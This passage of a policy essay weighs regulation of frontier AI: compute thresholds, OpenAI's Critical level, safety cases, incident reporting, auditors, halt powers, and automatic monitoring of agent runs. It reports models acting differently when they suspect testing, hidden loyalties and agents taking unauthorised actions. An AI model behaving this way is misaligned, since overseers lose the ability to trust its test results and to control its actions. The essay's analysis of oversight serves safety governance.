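where $N$ is the number of parameters (internal settings) that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. With 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $6 \times 10^{25}$. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer would have to assess and reduce that risk. California and Illinois set the line at $10^{26}$, so the same model would fall outside their laws, however capable it turned out to be.

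Illinois' heaviest duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. California's law covers a developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company can therefore come under the law before the model exists.

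When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he objected that it relied on model size without adequately considering whether companies used the systems in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes much lighter duties but also has a computing threshold. His objection still applies, because the law would cover a large model that only sorts photographs but not a smaller one that runs a power grid.

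Thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could match today's $10^{26}$ model with $10^{25}$ operations in a little over two years. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate smaller models directly. Regulators could check whether a threshold is outdated by testing a few models below it each year for the dangerous skills that larger ones have.

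Even a well-placed threshold needs a penalty that companies notice. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million per violation, and private citizens can't sue under the law, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's rules for general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

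### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Companies can test for dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on a proxy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level and during development for models at the "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

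On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The designation affected who could use which abilities but didn't stop the release. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

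The outcome may have been sensible, but OpenAI wrote the levels, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were enough, so no outsider could have insisted on a stricter reading. OpenAI also confirmed the level at the end of Astra's development, although the level is supposed to govern that development.

A framework like this fails if the company tests too late or too gently, or changes a level when a model is about to reach it. Outsiders might notice these failures if independent testers keep finding more than the company did, or if the company rewrites its levels shortly before a release.

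State laws give company frameworks some legal force. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. A developer that departs from its published framework can face a penalty, but a vague framework gives it less to violate than a precise one. California's November recommendations would address this problem by having the state set minimum standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

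### Asking for evidence about goals

Someone who holds the goals account would make permission depend on what a model pursues as well as what it can do. Most of the American state bills that CSIS compared include loss of control among the risks developers must address, but none of the laws in force sets a rate of misbehaviour above which training or release must stop.

Choosing such a rate is hard because a clean test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model takes no forbidden action in $n$ test runs. If its true rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, of about

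$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the model might still misbehave in 0.3% of runs. If the company runs a million tasks a month, 3,000 of them could involve forbidden actions. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same when it suspects a test. Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's tests but later carried out simulated attacks in UK AISI's, which is a good reason to doubt the first assumption.

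Auditors looking for hidden loyalties need more access to a model than its customers have. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed to find the concealed objective was the one limited to customer access, so a law that gave auditors no more than that would achieve little. A natural time to require an audit is when a model takes on a sensitive job, such as military planning or research on its own successors, and a government can enforce the requirement as a buyer. An audit can fail without anyone noticing, because a model with a dormant loyalty behaves like a model with none. Regulators could measure how often this happens by planting known loyalties in practice models and counting how many the auditors find.

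In September 2026, OpenAI proposed going further and requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, so training would stop when nobody knows whether a model is safe, rather than continue as it does under most other rules.

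Other industries have long experience with safety cases. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe.

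An AI company under pressure to finish a training run has a much stronger motive to assume this. If reviewers never send a safety case back for more work, they are probably not doing their job. Another bad sign would be an incident of a kind that an approved case had dismissed as implausible. OpenAI's proposal needs legislation. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the company urged Congress in the same month to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

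### Deadlines, waits and halts

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Illinois will allow 72 hours in ordinary cases. California's November recommendations would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). They would also make companies report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Companies would then clearly have to report attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

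In both states the reporting deadlines run from when the developer finds the incident, so none of them would have made OpenAI find the Medicare break-in sooner. A better form would require both the date the incident began and the date the company discovered it. A regulator could then see which companies are slow to notice incidents. The number of reports alone is a poor guide, since a company that reports no incidents may be safe or may not be looking for them.

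A waiting period before release gives outsiders time to test a model and defenders time to prepare. One proposed California ballot measure would let a new commission delay some expansions of AI capabilities, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The federal executive order of June 2026 is much weaker because showing models to the government before release is voluntary. A waiting period works only if it applies to everyone, like the batch auctions that reduce the value of speed on an exchange. It also doesn't restrict a company's internal use of a model. If a company's internal systems are far more capable than the ones awaiting approval, the waiting period doesn't limit its use of its most powerful systems.

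California's recommendations therefore include a limit on internal use. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel such research as something else. A cap on the share would also let a company expand this research by buying more chips for other purposes. With a 10% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 for automated research. If it bought another 200,000 chips to serve customers, it could use 30,000. The state would need to cap the amount of computing power used for this research as well.

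By mid-2026, lawmakers seemed to have almost abandoned the idea of a power to order a halt. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained the "kill switch" from California's vetoed 2024 bill. By November, after the summer's attacks, the power to order a halt was one of the main recommendations. According to Al Bayan, the state would act only when a company could not or would not contain the danger. UA.News adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed.

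Officials would also need compelling evidence of the danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, but someone still has to know what evidence is enough. An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose one in 200 suspicious situations is a real emergency, and a certain warning sign appears in 95% of real emergencies and 2% of the others. When the sign appears, the chance that the emergency is real is

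$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.005}{0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.995} \approx 19\%.$$

Few judges would call that compelling, but a halt would still be worthwhile if the emergency would do more than about four times as much damage as a needless halt. The state could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a pause of a few hours than for one of several months. Because real emergencies will be rare, officials can learn whether the power works only through timed drills in which a company has to stop its agents and its cloud suppliers have to cut off access.

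### Auditors and who reads their reports

Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits. From 2028, auditors will check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will get the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The concern is fair, and auditing a company against its own framework doesn't remove it, because a company can pass by keeping modest promises.

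California has regulated the auditors first. AB 1405 will bar anyone who isn't registered from selling audits of compliance with state AI law, and it forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organisation". Neither law requires developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. Developers do have a legal incentive to get one, because a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm from a model, though the audit isn't conclusive. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that each state would end up with its own standards.

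Auditors also depend on the laboratories they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. California's advisers suggest that state officials could assign auditors instead.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence for this. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less. Assigning auditors would probably help with AI too, but nobody can yet check a model's goals as easily as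 a second inspector can remeasure a factory's smoke.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company year-round, could catch problems that an annual visit would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. But while the promise is voluntary, the company decides what they may see and publish. An evaluator who can only give advice also has no voting power by Banzhaf's measure. California's plan would give evaluators full access and send their findings to the state unredacted. If a company couldn't show that it was following the rules, a court could block further development until it did. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. Evaluators may also come to share the views of the people they work with. Warning signs would include evaluators taking jobs at the company or repeated reports of the same unfixed problem.

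The written terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence look similar. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a committee of the company's board.

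The reports go to that board committee, and no public authority receives them. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord names no government auditor and no common way of testing. A company that commissioned an assessment and got a damning result could therefore keep it from outsiders and still comply fully with the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules.

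Supporters can reply that six rivals agreed within weeks to steps that Congress hasn't managed to legislate. The Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, if the Accord fails, the public will most likely find out through another attack.

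### A regulator with resources for two measures

Suppose a regulator can impose only two measures on a company with a two-month lead. The company's own tests provide the only evidence about its models' goals, and it takes 30 days to notice when an agent breaks its limits. Assume agents begin ten serious unauthorised actions a year, and the harm from each becomes irreversible after three days.

The regulator considers three options. It could obtain the power to order a halt. It could require a safety case, which might make the company improve its training and test instructions enough to halve the number of actions. Or it could require software that monitors every run and automatically pauses suspicious ones, which might catch 80% of the actions in time.

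| Measures | Irreversible harms per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Power to order a halt | 10 |
| Safety case | 5 |
| Monitoring with automatic pause | 2 |
| Monitoring with automatic pause, and power to order a halt | 2 |
| Monitoring with automatic pause, and safety case | 1 |

The halt power achieves nothing by itself here because officials would hear of each action four weeks too late. Even if the company noticed each action in 15 days instead of 30, all ten harms would still happen. The regulator should therefore choose monitoring first and the safety case second.

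The figures are invented, and the most doubtful is the 80%. If the monitor caught less than half of the actions, the safety case would be the better first choice. The regulator can test the monitor by staging harmless violations without telling the staff who watch the alerts. If the safety case were a formality and prevented only 5% of the actions, embedded evaluators would be the better second choice, because they could examine the models' goals directly.

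Monitoring barely slows the company, so the regulator can impose it on one company immediately. Requiring a safety case can stop training for months, and a rival could take the lead within two months. Unless that requirement covers every company near the frontier, it may only change which company builds the dangerous system. A computing threshold would add little, because this company is already above any threshold a legislature is likely to set.

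### If the lead is long and the systems obey

Now suppose the company is two years ahead and good outside evidence shows that its systems do what the owner tells them. Unauthorised actions are rare, so monitoring for them finds almost nothing, and the company rightly passes its safety case. But neither the monitoring nor the safety case limits what the owner can order the systems to do, which is now the main danger.

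A 60-day wait would now use up about 8% of the company's lead instead of all of it, but it wouldn't help much, because the same owner would still be far ahead at the end. The power to order a halt is more useful, provided that officials are willing to use it against the company and the owner doesn't control whatever they need to enforce it. They may not be willing if the head of government is the owner's partner, and Forethought estimates that such a partnership is one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

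In this case the regulator should spend its money on embedded evaluators and an access rule. The evaluators would look for hidden loyalties and inspect records of how the company uses its best systems internally. They should report to a legislature or court as well as to the executive, so that one official friendly to the company can't suppress a finding. The access rule would give those institutions, and the people who defend important networks, a model as good as the company's own. Cotra's broader proposal is that companies sell any model they use internally.

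Trouble would be likely if evaluators lost access to some of the company's records, or if staff who had raised objections began to leave. The regulator should also keep testing the claim that the systems obey. If the only evidence for that claim came from the company, the regulator would be back in the first case and would also have to worry about a longer lead.

### Measures that work against each other

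More money wouldn't resolve some of these conflicts. A government that wants to slow AI development could most easily control a single licensed project, since there would be no race to stop and only one set of data centres to inspect. But whoever ran that project would hold the only frontier systems. A powerful regulator creates a milder version of the problem. The commission in California's proposed ballot measure could review companies' plans, renew or revoke their yearly certificates, delay new capabilities and issue emergency orders. An official with all these powers could punish a company for political reasons and find a safety justification afterwards.

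Dividing the powers makes this harder. One agency could set standards, another could order a short halt, and a court could decide whether to extend it. But division also slows the response, which matters most in the emergencies that justify the powers. Letting officials act alone for a few days and requiring a court's approval after that seems a reasonable compromise, because a company can recover from a wrongful three-day halt.

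Wide access, by contrast, makes misuse more likely. Suppose one organisation in a thousand would misuse a powerful hacking model. If 2,000 organisations have it, the chance that at least one misuses it is $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. If only 50 have it, the chance falls to about 5%, but the other 1,950 have to defend themselves without it, and the 50 gain an advantage over them.

The right balance depends on what victims can repair. Defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it, so a regulator might give them the model before everyone else. People have no comparable fix for a new virus, so a developer has more reason to withhold dangerous biological abilities permanently. A single rule for the whole model can't delay access to some abilities and permanently withhold others. Anthropic's practice of selling the same model with different safeguards to different customers comes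 closer, though it leaves Anthropic to decide who counts as a defender.

Obedience creates the hardest conflict, because making systems better at following instructions reduces the risk of attacks like the one on Hugging Face but also makes the systems more useful to someone planning a coup. Training models to refuse clearly illegal orders would limit this danger. But the Pentagon treated built-in refusals as a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld one of its designations, so a company that adds refusals may lose government customers to one that doesn't. A legislature could change that by making such refusals a condition of every government contract, but it would have to act before officials came to depend on systems that never refuse.
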